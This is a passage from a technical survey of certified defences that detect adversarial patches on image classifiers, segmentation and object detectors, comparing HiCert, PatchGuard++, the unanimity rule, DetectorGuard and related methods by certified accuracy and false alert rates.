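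Suppose a detector uses nine masks in a 3×3 arrangement, τ is 0.8, and the image shows a stop sign. The classifier mislabels two of the clean copies as "yield", with confidences of 0.60 and 0.45. Both are below 0.8, so HiCert certifies the image.

The table shows two attacks. In one, only the centre mask hides the whole patch, and in the other, only the bottom-right mask does. Both patches are as strong as possible and produce "yield" with a confidence of 0.97 in every copy where any part of them is visible. The last three rows compare HiCert with the unanimity rule and with PatchGuard++, which Xiang and Mittal designed to ignore disagreeing copies whose confidence is τ or lower.

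| What f classifies | Clean image | Patch under centre mask | Patch under bottom-right mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | stop | yield | yield |
| Centre hidden | yield, 0.60 | yield, 0.60 | yield, 0.97 |
| Middle right hidden | yield, 0.45 | yield, 0.97 | yield, 0.97 |
| Bottom right hidden | stop, 0.90 | yield, 0.97 | stop, 0.90 |
| Each of the other six | stop, 0.95 | yield, 0.97 | yield, 0.97 |
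| Unanimity rule | alert | **silent, "yield"** | alert |
| PatchGuard++ | silent, "stop" | **silent, "yield"** | alert |
| HiCert | alert | alert | alert |

When the patch is under the centre mask, all nine copies agree with the full image, and only HiCert detects the attack, because one copy's confidence, 0.60, is below τ. If τ were 0.5, HiCert would miss the attack, but it would not have issued the certificate either, because 0.60 is above 0.5.

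HiCert certifies the clean sign but also raises an alert on it. PatchGuard++ classifies the clean sign correctly without an alert, but it does not certify the sign and fails to detect the attack.

HiCert can also raise an alert when the unanimity rule does not. If the classifier labels all nine copies of another clean sign "stop", but has a confidence of only 0.70 on one of them, both methods certify the sign and only HiCert raises an alert.

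### The sweep on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues ran all three rules with the same masked autoencoder, the same 36 masks and 32×32-pixel patches. Their counts at τ = 0.8 divide the correctly classified images into four groups, as percentages of all images. The two middle figures follow by subtraction:

| Masked copies of the clean image | Share | Unanimity rule | HiCert | PatchGuard++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
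| All correct and confident | 42.4 | certified, silent | certified, silent | certified, silent |
| All correct, some unsure | 26.9 | certified, silent | certified, alert | uncertified, silent |
| Some wrong, all of those unsure | 12.7 | uncertified, alert | certified, alert | uncertified, silent |
| Some wrong and confident | 0.5 | uncertified, alert | uncertified, alert | uncertified, alert |

HiCert and PatchGuard++ differ only in the two middle groups. HiCert certifies these images and raises an alert on them, and PatchGuard++ does neither. The share that one detector certifies is therefore the share on which the other stays silent, as the full sweep shows (in per cent):

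| Rule | Certified accuracy | Correct and silent | False alert rate | Wrong and silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.9 | 13.7 | 82.4 | 0.2 | 17.4 |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4 | 82.0 | 0.7 | 17.2 |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.7 | 51.5 | 81.2 | 1.5 | 16.7 |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.6 | 57.0 | 80.0 | 3.1 | 15.7 |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4 | 77.9 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Unanimity rule | 69.3 | 69.3 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
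| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9 | 61.4 | 25.6 | 3.7 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.6 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 30.9 | 2.7 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 81.2 | 51.5 | 37.6 | 1.8 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0 | 42.4 | 48.6 | 1.1 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4 | 13.7 | 83.4 | 0.2 |

As τ rises, PatchGuard++ raises fewer alerts than the unanimity rule, and HiCert raises more. At τ = 0.9, PatchGuard++ hardly ever raises an alert, and its answers are about as accurate as the classifier's alone. At the same threshold, HiCert certifies all but 0.1% of the images that the classifier gets right, but it answers only about one clean image in seven without an alert.

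### Whether the certificates are worth the alerts

At τ = 0.8, HiCert's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point below the classifier's accuracy of 82.5%. Zhou and colleagues present this as a new state of the art and argue that users of safety-critical systems should accept the extra alerts, just as nuclear power plants interrupt operation for maintenance and earthquake warning systems produce many false alarms. They recommend τ = 0.8 for such users and lower values for those who need fewer alerts. By their count, HiCert at 0.8 still labels without an alert 61% of the images that the unanimity rule certifies and labels without an alert, while the share of clean images that get a wrong label and no alert falls to a sixth of its level under the unanimity rule.

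Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, make the same argument for a detector of faint changes to the whole image. They accept false alerts as long as a fallback exists, such as a safe stop for a car or a human reviewer for uploaded pictures, because missing an attack is worse.

The objection to HiCert is that it never adds an image that is both certified and silent. If the classifier is right and HiCert is silent, all the copies are correct, so the unanimity rule would also have certified the image. The 12.7 points of certified accuracy that HiCert gains at τ = 0.8 all come from images that already caused an alert without a patch. HiCert also raises alerts on another 26.9% of images, which reduces the share that is both certified and silent from 69.3% to 42.4%. In total, it raises an alert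 on more than half of all clean images.

The new certificates still have some value because they rule out attacks on these images that the unanimity rule might miss. The share of all images, including misclassified ones, without a certificate falls from 30.7% to 6.2%. This reduction matters most against an attacker who can choose which sign to patch.

Compared with the unanimity rule, a detector that always raises an alert gains 13.2 points of certified accuracy and loses all 69.3 points of silent correct answers, or 0.19 points gained for each point lost. HiCert gains 1.09 points for each point lost at τ = 0.5, 0.47 at 0.8 and 0.24 at 0.9. Its alerts are therefore much better targeted than the baseline's at 0.5 and 0.8, but only slightly better at 0.9. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.8 gains 4.1 points of certified accuracy but loses 19.0 points of silent correct answers, so with this network a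 threshold near 0.5 seems better for most users.

With larger patches, HiCert's certified accuracy obscures its false alerts even more. Zhou and colleagues report that HiCert at τ = 0.8 keeps over 90% of its certified accuracy when the patch grows from 16 to 112 pixels, while the unanimity rule keeps only 65.6%. They do not give the false alert rate, but it follows from their results for PatchGuard++, because that detector certifies exactly the correctly classified images on which HiCert raises no alert. For 112-pixel patches, PatchGuard++ certifies about 22% of all images, so HiCert raises an alert on nearly three quarters of the images that the classifier gets right.

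### Other images and other networks

The same relation gives the false alert rates on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, for which Zhou and colleagues report only accuracies. The patches cover 2.4% and 2% of the image, and the classifier is right on 90.2% and 97.5% of clean images. All figures are in per cent:

| Rule | CIFAR-100, certified | False alerts | GTSRB, certified | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
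| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.9 | 18.8 | 0.3 | 39.9 | 0.9 |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 52.0 | 2.0 | 54.1 | 5.9 |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 69.2 | 10.0 | 69.0 | 17.2 |
| Unanimity rule | 75.0 | 16.9 | 74.3 | 23.8 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 81.2 | 23.3 | 80.7 | 29.2 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 88.4 | 42.4 | 91.7 | 44.5 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 89.9 | 79.2 | 96.6 | 59.1 |

High thresholds make more sense on traffic signs than on ImageNet. At τ = 0.8, HiCert gains 17.4 points of certified accuracy on GTSRB and loses 20.2 points of silent answers, a much smaller loss per point gained than on ImageNet. One reason is that the unanimity rule leaves many correctly classified signs uncertified. Training on masked signs can reduce that number without adding alerts, so a defender should probably try it before raising the threshold.

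Zhou and colleagues also tested HiCert on ImageNet with a plain vision transformer and a ResNet-50. Their text appears to swap the two networks' figures for HiCert and PatchGuard++. It lists 57.8% for PatchGuard++ on the ResNet, more than the unanimity rule's 55.9%, although PatchGuard++ has the stricter certificate. With the figures swapped back, the results for τ = 0.8 are:

| Base classifier | Unanimity, certified and silent | HiCert, certified | HiCert, certified and silent |
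|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 69.3 | 82.0 | 42.4 |
| Plain vision transformer | 64.9 | 73.6 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 45.5 |

With the plain transformer, HiCert gains 8.7 points and loses only 7.1. With the masked autoencoder, the result is almost the same at τ = 0.5, with 8.6 points gained and 7.9 lost. The plain transformer seems to be more confident in general, so the same τ is a milder threshold for it. A defender therefore cannot copy τ from one network to another.

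In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) set the threshold from data. They defend robots controlled by a network that turns camera images into movements. Two masked copies of an image almost never produce exactly the same movement, so the defence accepts differences up to a tolerance. To choose it, they record n clean runs of the robot and find the smallest tolerance at which each run would pass. They then use the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these values, where α is the share of clean runs they are willing to reject. With 99 runs and α = 10%, this is the 90th value. A new clean run then has at most a 10% chance of failing, provided it comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

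A defender could choose HiCert's τ in a similar way, from the lowest confidence among the copies of each clean image. However, at any τ, HiCert raises at least as many alerts as the unanimity rule, which raises an alert on 24.1% of clean ImageNet images with the masked autoencoder. A defender who can tolerate alerts on only 10% of clean images needs a classifier whose predictions agree across copies more often, or must suppress alerts as PatchGuard++ does and give up certificates.

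HiCert runs faster with fewer, larger masks. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the number of masks from 36 to 4 on 5,000 ImageNet images, the time per image fell from 155 to 20 milliseconds. The share of certified images hardly changed, but the false alert rate rose by about 5%.

### Misclassified images

The unanimity rule can certify almost none of the images that the classifier gets wrong. HiCert with the masked autoencoder certifies about 21% of them at τ = 0.5, 68% at 0.8 and 87% at 0.9. It raises an alert on each of these certified images even before a patch is added, and the certificate guarantees that no patch within the patch bound can remove the alert and leave a wrong label. For the misread cliff sign, the car would still get its warning after the attack.

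At τ = 0.8, HiCert also reduces the share of clean images that get a wrong label without an alert, from 6.6% under the unanimity rule to 1.1%. For the remaining 1.1%, all copies agree on the wrong label with high confidence. But most of the additional alerts are on correctly labeled images. Only 29% of HiCert's alerts on clean images at this threshold accompany a wrong label, compared with 45% under the unanimity rule, so each alert is weaker evidence of a wrong label.

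These results depend heavily on the network. At τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies only about 6% of the images that the plain transformer misclassifies and 13% of those that the ResNet-50 misclassifies. HiCert relies on the classifier assigning low confidence to its wrong predictions, and these two networks often assign them high confidence.

The same group, Zhou and colleagues, did not pursue this goal in its next defence, *MRCert*. They assume that the classifier labels the clean image correctly, and they compare labels under up to four masks at once without using confidence.

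### Images that remain uncertified

At τ = 0.9, HiCert still leaves 2.5% of the ImageNet images without a certificate. Zhou and colleagues found two main kinds of these images, one of which contains objects from two classes. For example, a picture labelled "flagpole" also shows a church, and when a mask hides the flag, the classifier outputs "church" with a confidence of 0.96.

In other pictures the mask changes what the object appears to be. A combination lock whose dial lies under the mask looks like an ordinary padlock, and the classifier labels it a padlock with a confidence of 0.95. Zhou and colleagues point out that the masks are larger than the patch, so even during an attack they hide some of the original image. A 64-pixel mask covers four times the area of a 32-pixel patch. A detector that could use the remaining three quarters might still recognise the dial, if the patch does not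 cover it.

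## How attacks pass on images without a certificate

An attack can get past the unanimity rule only if the classifier already mislabels a masked copy of the clean image, like the stop sign that it read as "yield" under one mask. The attacker places the patch in the area covered by that mask and designs it to make the classifier give the same wrong label to the full image and all the other copies.

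### One wrong copy out of nine

Suppose a detector uses nine masks of 96×96 pixels on a 224×224 image, which is enough to cover any patch of up to 32×32 pixels. The image shows a 50 km/h sign. The classifier labels the full image and eight of the masked copies correctly, but outputs "80" when the mask hides the centre.

A 32-pixel patch in the exact middle of the image lies fully under the centre mask, and none of the other eight masks touches it. The table compares three patches, each strong enough to dictate the label wherever any part of it is visible:

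| What f classifies | Clean sign | Middle patch for "80" | Middle patch for "120" | Top-left corner patch for "80" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 50 | 80 | 120 | 80 |
| Centre hidden | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Top left hidden | 50 | 80 | 120 | 50 |
| Each of the other seven | 50 | 80 | 120 | 80 |
| Result | alert | **silent, "80"** | alert | alert |

Only the first patch succeeds. The second is in the right place, but its label differs from the one the classifier gives the centre copy. The third has the right label, but the classifier labels the sign correctly when a mask covers the patch.

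Huang and colleagues found a real case of this failure in the picture that split their transformer's predictions between "mud turtle" and "terrapin". After they changed part of the image, all 122 predictions were "terrapin". That total matches the full image plus 121 masked copies, so they probably used the masks for patches 33 to 48 pixels wide.

They write that most earlier work ignores this failure, and cite the expectation in *Minority Reports Defense* that blocks will rarely vote for a wrong class. This is a little unfair to McCoyd and colleagues, who state in their security analysis that an attacker can escape detection by placing the sticker where a block abstains or already votes for the attacker's label.

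### What the absence of an alert proves

If the detector receives a patched image x' and outputs a label a without an alert, then for any mask M that hides the patch

a = f(x' with M hidden) = f(x with M hidden)

The first equality holds because all the labels agree, and the second because the two masked copies are identical. The output is therefore the classifier's label for the scene with the patch region hidden. That label may still be wrong, and the equation does not show that the original image had a certificate.

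The equation limits the labels an attacker can produce without an alert to those that the classifier already gives to some masked copy of the clean image. For the mud turtle, only two of ImageNet's 1,000 labels qualify, so no patch within the patch bound could make the detector output "rifle" without an alert. A developer can list these labels for every test image and check whether any of them would be dangerous. Certified accuracy doesn't reflect this danger, because a turtle that an attacker can turn into a terrapin and a 50 km/h sign that an attacker can turn into an 80 each count as one uncertified image.

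HiCert shortens the list further, to labels that at least one copy receives with confidence τ or higher. PatchGuard++ has no such limit, because Xiang and Mittal allow even the copy that hides the patch to abstain.

### Whether the attacker controls the mistake

The attacker cannot change the copy that hides the patch, but determines which copy that is by choosing where to put the patch. Huang and colleagues are therefore only half right when they reply that no attacker controls the classifier's mistakes on that copy.

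In the example with nine masks, the centre mask alone hides 63×63 of the 193×193 possible patch positions, or 10.7%. Detecting a patch at a random position would therefore depend on the misread copy about one time in nine. An attacker who has tested the classifier on a photograph of the sign can choose such a position every time.

The argument works better for natural disturbances, such as a blurred spot on the lens or an unfamiliar object in the scene, because nobody places them in the worst position or designs them to produce a particular label. Huang and colleagues want to detect these as well as attacks. The proof covers them if they fit within the patch bound, since it allows any content in the patch.

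### Certified accuracy as a probability

Since the detector cannot guarantee any individual answer, Huang and colleagues interpret certified accuracy as a statistical guarantee. For an image drawn from a given distribution, θ is the probability that the prediction is correct and no attacker can make it wrong without being detected. They estimate θ by the certified accuracy on clean test images. For their original transformer on ImageNet with 2% patches, θ is 67.2%, so the classifier misclassifies a copy that hides the patch on at most 32.8% of images.

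This estimate already allows for the attacker's choice of position, because an image gets no certificate if even one of its occluded copies is misclassified, wherever the occlusion falls. But it assumes that the image is chosen at random before the attacker acts, so θ does not give the chances of success for an attacker who can choose among many road signs.

Huang and colleagues also use θ for the chance that an answer without an alert is correct, but this is a different probability. Suppose an attacker puts a harmful patch on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. About 672 have certificates, so the detector raises an alert on them. In the worst case, the other 328 all pass with wrong labels, so every answer without an alert is wrong. On clean pictures, 91.4% of answers without an alert are correct. The probability therefore depends on how common attacks are, and it isn't 67.2% in either of these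 cases.

The estimate also holds only if the images in use resemble the test images. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error would be only about 0.2 percentage points, but a different kind of image can shift the result far more. PatchCensor's certified accuracy fell by 22 points when the researchers shrank the objects in CIFAR-10 pictures to 20×20 pixels, and moving a camera further away has a similar effect. Rain, darkness or a different lens could also change certified accuracy, so a defender would have to measure it again under those conditions.

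Huang and colleagues defend their approach by pointing out that recovery certificates do not guarantee a correct label either. On CIFAR-10, 99.8% of PatchCensor's answers without an alert were correct, compared with 97.9% of the answers certified by PatchGuard and 97.1% of those certified by Levine and Feizi's method. With the shrunken objects, PatchCensor stayed at 99.8%, while PatchGuard fell to 78.7% and Levine and Feizi's method to 83.1%. But these results are for clean images, and only a recovery certificate for the incoming image guarantees that a patch has not changed the answer.

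### Attacks on 1,500 images

Zhou and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed in practice against the unanimity rule, HiCert and PatchGuard++, all with the masked autoencoder as the base classifier. They used 500 images each from ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, and square patches 32, 64 or 96 pixels wide on 224×224 images. For each image and patch size, the attack started from 80 random patches and adjusted each in 150 steps, which gives up to 12,000 patched versions.

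The attack had full access to the base classifier, including its gradients, which show how to change the pixels to make a wrong label more likely. It used no knowledge of the detectors. After every step, the researchers checked whether each detector raised an alert. If a detector missed even one harmful version of an image, it was counted as defeated on that image. The defence success ratio is the share of images for which the detector caught every harmful version.

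Under the unanimity rule, the attack succeeded on more than a quarter of the ImageNet images at every patch size. Across the three sizes, it succeeded on 18.6% to 27.7% of the CIFAR-100 images and 6.8% to 18.8% of the traffic signs. HiCert's defence success ratio was above 80% for every dataset and patch size.

Zhou and colleagues give one direct comparison on ImageNet but don't state the patch size. The defence success ratio was 94% for HiCert at τ = 0.8 and 67.2% for the unanimity rule. For PatchGuard++, they report 6.4% to 49.4%, also at τ = 0.8. The 6.4% figure is probably from τ = 0.9, because at 0.8 the proof alone protects about 22% of the images even against 112-pixel patches.

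HiCert's lead is real, but the measure ignores its many false alerts and would give 100% to a detector that always raises one.

The measure also counts some ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. With masks for 32-pixel patches, the unanimity rule gives a wrong label without an alert on 6.6% of clean ImageNet images. Almost any patch that does not change those labels will count as a success, so perhaps a quarter of the successes on ImageNet would have been errors even without an attack.

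### How tight the proofs are

A certificate guarantees that attacks within the patch bound will fail, so the defence success ratio should be at least as high as the certified ratio. The gap between them shows how many uncertified images survived this particular attack. The table makes the comparison for the unanimity rule, assuming that the smallest patches produced the fewest successful attacks:

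| Images | No certificate | Successfully attacked, 32-pixel patch | Attacked share of uncertified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 30.7% | over 25% | over 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.0% | 18.6% | about 75% |
| GTSRB | 25.7% | 6.8% | about 26% |

The last column is approximate because the certificates come from the full test sets and the attack results from 500 images. The CIFAR-100 certificates are also for slightly larger patches, of 35 pixels. Zhou and colleagues group CIFAR-100 with ImageNet, where the attack succeeded on almost all the uncertified images.

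On ImageNet, few safe images lack a certificate. McCoyd and colleagues suspected that many of their uncertified images were secure, but that does not seem to hold for this network and these photographs. One likely reason is that ImageNet has many similar classes. An attack aimed at any wrong label will often produce the runner-up, such as "terrapin", which is also the label the classifier tends to give the copies it misclassifies.

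The attack failed on three quarters of the uncertified traffic signs, either because no successful patch exists or because the attack did not find it. An attacker who knew the detector would start with a mask under which the classifier gives a wrong label, place the patch where only that mask hides it, and train the patch to produce this label in the full image and all the other masked copies at once. With 36 masks, each training step would take 36 runs of the classifier instead of one. Zhou and colleagues did not try this, so 26% is a lower limit on the share of uncertified signs an attacker could exploit.

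The gap between the two ratios also widened as the patches grew. The classifier gets more copies wrong under the larger masks, but an attacker still has to find a patch that works in all the other copies.

### Attacks outside the threat model

If the patch is too large for any mask to hide, part of it remains visible in every copy. A strong enough patch can then produce any label without an alert, even on a certified image. As a camera approaches a sign, a sticker that is 32 pixels wide at 20 metres grows to about 64 pixels at 10 metres and 128 at 5 metres, too wide for the 96-pixel masks in the example to cover. A system that crops the sign and rescales it to a fixed size avoids this problem, because the sticker then covers the same share of the picture at every distance.

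Several small patches can have the same effect as one large patch. If two patches are in opposite corners, each of the nine masks leaves at least one of them visible. Huang and colleagues left multiple patches to future work because the number of masked copies might become too large.

The proof also assumes that the patch changes nothing outside its own square. A change in daylight alone does not violate this assumption, because the clean image in the proof is the picture the camera would have taken at the same moment without the patch. But that picture may have no certificate, even if a photograph of the same sign on a brighter day has one.

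A patch that changes the lighting is a more serious problem. If a shiny sticker causes glare across the sign, or a bright one makes a camera with automatic exposure darken the whole picture, the masked copies of the clean and patched images are no longer identical. Resizing and image compression can also spread a patch's influence by a few pixels. A defender can allow for that spread by raising the patch bound slightly, but only a mask covering the whole image would hide a change in exposure.

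### Alerts caused on purpose

Disabling the system by triggering alerts is much easier than getting a wrong label past it. A patch can trigger an alert on a certified image by changing just one label, but to pass without an alert it has to produce the same wrong label in the full image and in every copy where it is visible. By the theorem, any patch that makes the classifier mislabel a certified image triggers an alert, which is what an attacker trying to disable the system wants.

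The confidence threshold affects how easily an attacker can disable the detector by setting it off. Under HiCert, the attacker only has to reduce the confidence on one masked copy to below τ and does not need to change a label. PatchGuard++, which misses more attacks, is harder to set off because it ignores disagreeing copies with low confidence.

The damage depends on what the system does after an alert. In *CrossCert*, Zhou and colleagues mention discarding the image as one possible fallback. This would be dangerous in a car, because a sticker that triggers an alert on a stop sign would make the car ignore the sign, which may be the attacker's goal. If the car instead returns control to its driver, one sticker at a junction could interrupt every car that passes. At a checkpoint, an attacker gains less because an alert leads to a closer inspection of the person wearing the patch. However,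 many people with patches could overwhelm the inspectors.

Certified detection alone does not protect against such alerts. Preventing them requires a stronger guarantee, which Zhou and colleagues call unwavering certification. The system must return the label it gave the clean image and raise no alert, whatever the patch contains.

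## Two patches, segmentation and cross-checked defences

The proof of the unanimity rule requires at least one masked copy to hide everything the attacker changed, so a defender facing two patches needs different masks but can keep the same proof. If the network outputs something other than a single label, the defender must first define agreement between two copies. For object detection, Xiang and Mittal chose a different kind of proof.

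### Two patches

The simplest way to hide two patches is to apply two masks at once, which requires 630 masked copies of the image if there are 36 masks. Li and colleagues instead use a single large window of tokens that wraps around the image, so a window that runs off any edge continues from the opposite one.

If a row of q tokens is treated as a closed ring, a window of n + q/2 tokens can cover any two patches that each touch n neighbouring tokens. In one of the two directions around the ring, the second patch starts at most q/2 tokens after the first, so a window that starts with the first patch covers both. The same argument works for the columns. For 2% patches on the standard image, n is 3 and q is 14, so the window must be 3 + 7 = 10 tokens wide. It can start at any of the 196 tokens, which gives 196 copies.

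Without the joined edges, two patches in opposite corners would force the window to cover the whole image. Even with them, each copy loses a large part of the picture. The certified accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent, are:

| Tokens each patch can touch | Share hidden per copy | Plain transformer | DeiT | Masked autoencoder | Masked autoencoder, one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 41 | 22.2 | 35.5 | 42.0 | 77.7 |
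| 3×3 | 51 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 33.3 | 74.6 |
| 4×4 | 62 | 4.3 | 16.6 | 23.9 | 70.9 |
| 5×5 | 73 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 14.1 | 67.2 |
| 6×6 | 86 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 62.9 |

For 2% patches, adding a second patch lowers the masked autoencoder's certified accuracy from 74.6% to 33.3%. Much of this loss is probably due to the window's size. Two masks of 4×4 tokens can cover the same two patches while hiding at most 16% of the image, so using pairs of masks would probably certify many more images, but it would require about three times as many copies.

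Zhou and colleagues used pairs of masks when they tested HiCert on two patches. They also tested it against a single rectangle of unknown shape, using PatchCleanser's masks for that case. In each test the attacker could change 1% of the image in total, so the two squares were each about 16 pixels wide, compared with 22 pixels for a single square. The classifier was the masked autoencoder, and the results, from 5,000 ImageNet images, fit a threshold of τ = 0.8. The last column follows from the false alert rate and the classifier's accuracy of about 82.5%:

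| Patch | Certified accuracy | False alert rate | Correct and silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 82.0 | 47.1 | about 44 |
| One rectangle | 81.1 | 55.6 | about 37 |
| Two squares | 80.2 | 61.2 | about 32 |

The share of images that get a correct answer without an alert falls by more than a quarter from the first row to the last, though Zhou and colleagues describe the increase in false alerts as modest. Certified accuracy hardly changes because HiCert can certify an image and still raise an alert on it. The unanimity rule would certify between 32% and 80.2% of the images against two squares, since it certifies every image in the last column and none that HiCert leaves uncertified.

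### A label for every pixel

A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as "road" or "sky". This includes the pixels under a mask, and the network tends to label a black bar as a separate object. Since every pixel is masked in at least one copy, few pixels would get the same label in all the copies.

Yatsura and colleagues solve this by filling in the hidden region before the segmentation network processes the image. Their method, Demasked Smoothing, works as follows:

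1. Hide a full-height column of the image, and repeat this at regular intervals so that some column hides every possible patch.
2. Fill each hidden column with an inpainting network, which guesses the missing content from the rest of the picture.
3. Run the segmentation network on the full image and on every filled copy.
4. Compare the labels at each pixel, and raise an alert for that pixel unless they all agree.

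The output is the label map of the full image and a map of the alerts. The filled copy in which the column hides the patch is the same for the clean and the patched image, so its label map is also the same. Therefore, if all the labels for a pixel agree on the clean image, a patch cannot change that pixel's label without triggering an alert there. This holds for all certified pixels at once.

The guarantee covers changed labels, including those of pixels under the patch. If someone hangs a poster on a certified stretch of wall and the network correctly labels it "poster", the method raises an alert on those pixels, because the network still labels them "wall" in the copy of the image that hides the poster.

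Yatsura and colleagues tested patches covering 1% of the image on ADE20K, which has 150 classes, and COCO-Stuff-10K, which has 171. None of the segmentation networks needed extra training. The figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the other two:

| Images and network | Pixels correct and certified | Pixels correct with an alert | False alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, BEiT-B | 63.6 | 20.0 | 24 |
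| ADE20K, Swin | 61.4 | 20.3 | 25 |
| ADE20K, PSPNet | 60.6 | 20.1 | 25 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K, PSPNet | 47.1 | 21.4 | 31 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K, DeepLab v3 | 46.6 | 21.9 | 32 |

Yatsura and colleagues define their false alert ratio as a share of the correctly labelled pixels, but the 20.0% for BEiT-B with columns appears to be a share of all pixels. With full-width rows, BEiT-B certifies 58.3% of the pixels and the ratio is 25.2%. In both cases the certified share and the ratio add up to about 83.6%, as expected if the total is the network's accuracy per pixel. With columns, about a quarter of the correctly labelled pixels on ADE20K therefore trigger an alert without any attack.

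The first two networks are transformers and the other two are convolutional, yet on ADE20K PSPNet certifies only 3 points less than BEiT-B. The gap between transformers and convolutional networks was much larger in image classification. It may be smaller in segmentation because the defence fills in the hidden region before passing the picture to the segmentation network.

Filling the columns by inpainting is essential. On 200 ADE20K images, Swin's certified share was 62.9% with inpainted columns and 21.2% with black ones. Using a different inpainting network changed BEiT-B's result by less than one percentage point.

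Large areas such as road, building and sky make up most of the pixels. For classes that fill more than a fifth of the pictures they appear in, BEiT-B correctly labels 70.9% of the pixels of an average class, and 57.3% are also certified. Over all classes, the figures are 64.5% and 32.6%. The gap is wider for small objects because a mask can hide them completely, leaving no visible trace from which the inpainting network could restore them.

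The method is slow. Certifying the 2,000 ADE20K test images took about two hours on five V100 graphics cards, or about 18 seconds per image on one card. Recovery was faster, at 1.2 hours, but far less accurate. For patches half as large, recovery certified 46.2% of the pixels, and even on clean images the average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 53.1% to 24.9%.

Yatsura and colleagues also certify clean images against two patches, to estimate how often a recovery defence could certify an incoming image that may already contain one. The defence certifies such an image by checking that one more patch could not change the result. Two-patch certificates cover this case because an attacked image with one further patch differs from the clean one in two places. With patches covering 0.1% of the image, at least 42.0% of ADE20K pixels would pass the defence's check with the correct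 label, whatever the first patch contains.

### Hidden objects

An object detector finds the objects in a picture and draws a labelled box around each. In a hiding attack, a patch makes the detector miss an object, such as a person with the patch printed on their T-shirt. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) defends against this by running a second network alongside an ordinary detector.

The second network is a BagNet. DetectorGuard slides a window of 8×8 features across the feature map and scores each position for every object class and for "background". It marks positions where the combined score for some object is high, then erases the marks inside the ordinary detector's boxes. If a dense cluster of marks remains, the ordinary detector seems to have missed an object, and DetectorGuard raises an alert.

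DetectorGuard raises an alert only when the BagNet finds an object that the ordinary detector misses. If the ordinary detector finds an object that the BagNet misses, DetectorGuard keeps the box. The BagNet's frequent misses therefore cause no false alerts, but DetectorGuard cannot certify the objects it misses.

To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal first check that DetectorGuard finds it in the clean image. Then, for every patch position, they set to zero all the BagNet scores that the patch could influence. This is the worst an attacker can do, because DetectorGuard replaces negative scores with zero. They certify the object if a cluster of marks remains within its box for every position. Any patch that hides a certified object from the ordinary detector will then trigger an alert.

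Occlusion voting removes the patch from one copy of the image and relies on that copy being identical to a clean one. DetectorGuard leaves the patch in place and limits the damage it can do, which makes it more like interval bound propagation. DetectorGuard needs no masked copies, but its second network must have small receptive fields.

The guarantee is also narrower, because after an attack a box only has to cover part of the object, and its label may be wrong. Xiang and Mittal argue that a car will still stop if its detector labels another car as a pedestrian. The guarantee does not cover attacks that make the detector report nonexistent objects.

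The table shows results, in per cent, with YOLOv4 as the ordinary object detector. Average precision summarises how accurately the detector finds objects. The last three columns give the share of objects certified when the patch is far from the object, near it or on it. The patch covered about 0.6% of the picture. KITTI contains pictures taken from a car.

| Images | Average precision, alone / defended | Images with a false alert | Far | Near | On the object |
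|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 92.9 / 92.4 | 4.0 | 24.6 | 18.6 | 7.5 |
| MS COCO | 73.6 / 73.4 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| KITTI | 93.1 / 92.4 | 1.7 | 30.6 | 10.9 | 2.1 |

DetectorGuard rarely raises a false alert, but it certifies few objects. For a patch on a T-shirt, which belongs in the last column, it certifies at most 7.5% of objects. One reason is that many objects are tiny, and more than 44% of objects in MS COCO are smaller than the patch. DetectorGuard certifies large objects more often, including about 60% of the dogs in PASCAL VOC against nearby patches.

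If the two networks run in parallel on two graphics cards, the defence processes a PASCAL VOC image in 54 milliseconds, about as long as YOLOv4 takes alone. On one card, it takes roughly twice as long.

### Several labels in one image

A multi-label classifier lists every class of object in a picture without drawing boxes. In PatchDEMUX, Jacob and colleagues treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and apply a single-label defence to each one. They tested it with PatchCleanser, so their results are for recovery, not alerts. On MS COCO, average precision on clean images was 85.3%, compared with 91.1% for an undefended network, and the certified lower bound under attack was 44.9%. On PASCAL VOC, the bound was 56.0%.

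They can raise the bound when the attacker has only one patch. Suppose a patch can make the classifier miss a dog only when placed in the top left of the picture, and a bicycle only when placed in the bottom right. Neither answer is certified on its own, but no single patch can change both, so the classifier will still list at least one of the two objects.

The unanimity rule would fit the same framework. The detector would run the classifier once on each masked copy and raise an alert for any class whose predictions differ. In the photograph of a flagpole and a church that HiCert could not certify, "church" might then get a certificate, but "flagpole" still would not, because its prediction changes from yes to no when a mask hides the flag. In December 2025, Zhou and colleagues wrote that they knew of no work on certified patch detection for multi-label images and called it a promising direction.

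### Cross-checking two recovery defences

None of these detectors stops an attacker from triggering alerts on purpose, but CrossCert, designed by Zhou and colleagues, does for some images. It runs two different kinds of recovery defence on the same image, outputs the label from the first and uses the second as a check.

One of the two cross-checked defences can be PatchCleanser. The other takes a vote over small parts of the image, as Levine and Feizi's defence does. In an example from *CrossCert*, all five partial copies of a photograph get the label "panda", and a patch can affect at most two of them. If both change to "cat", "panda" still wins three votes to two.

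What CrossCert can promise for an image depends on which of the two defences certifies it. In outline, assuming that both defences label the clean image correctly:

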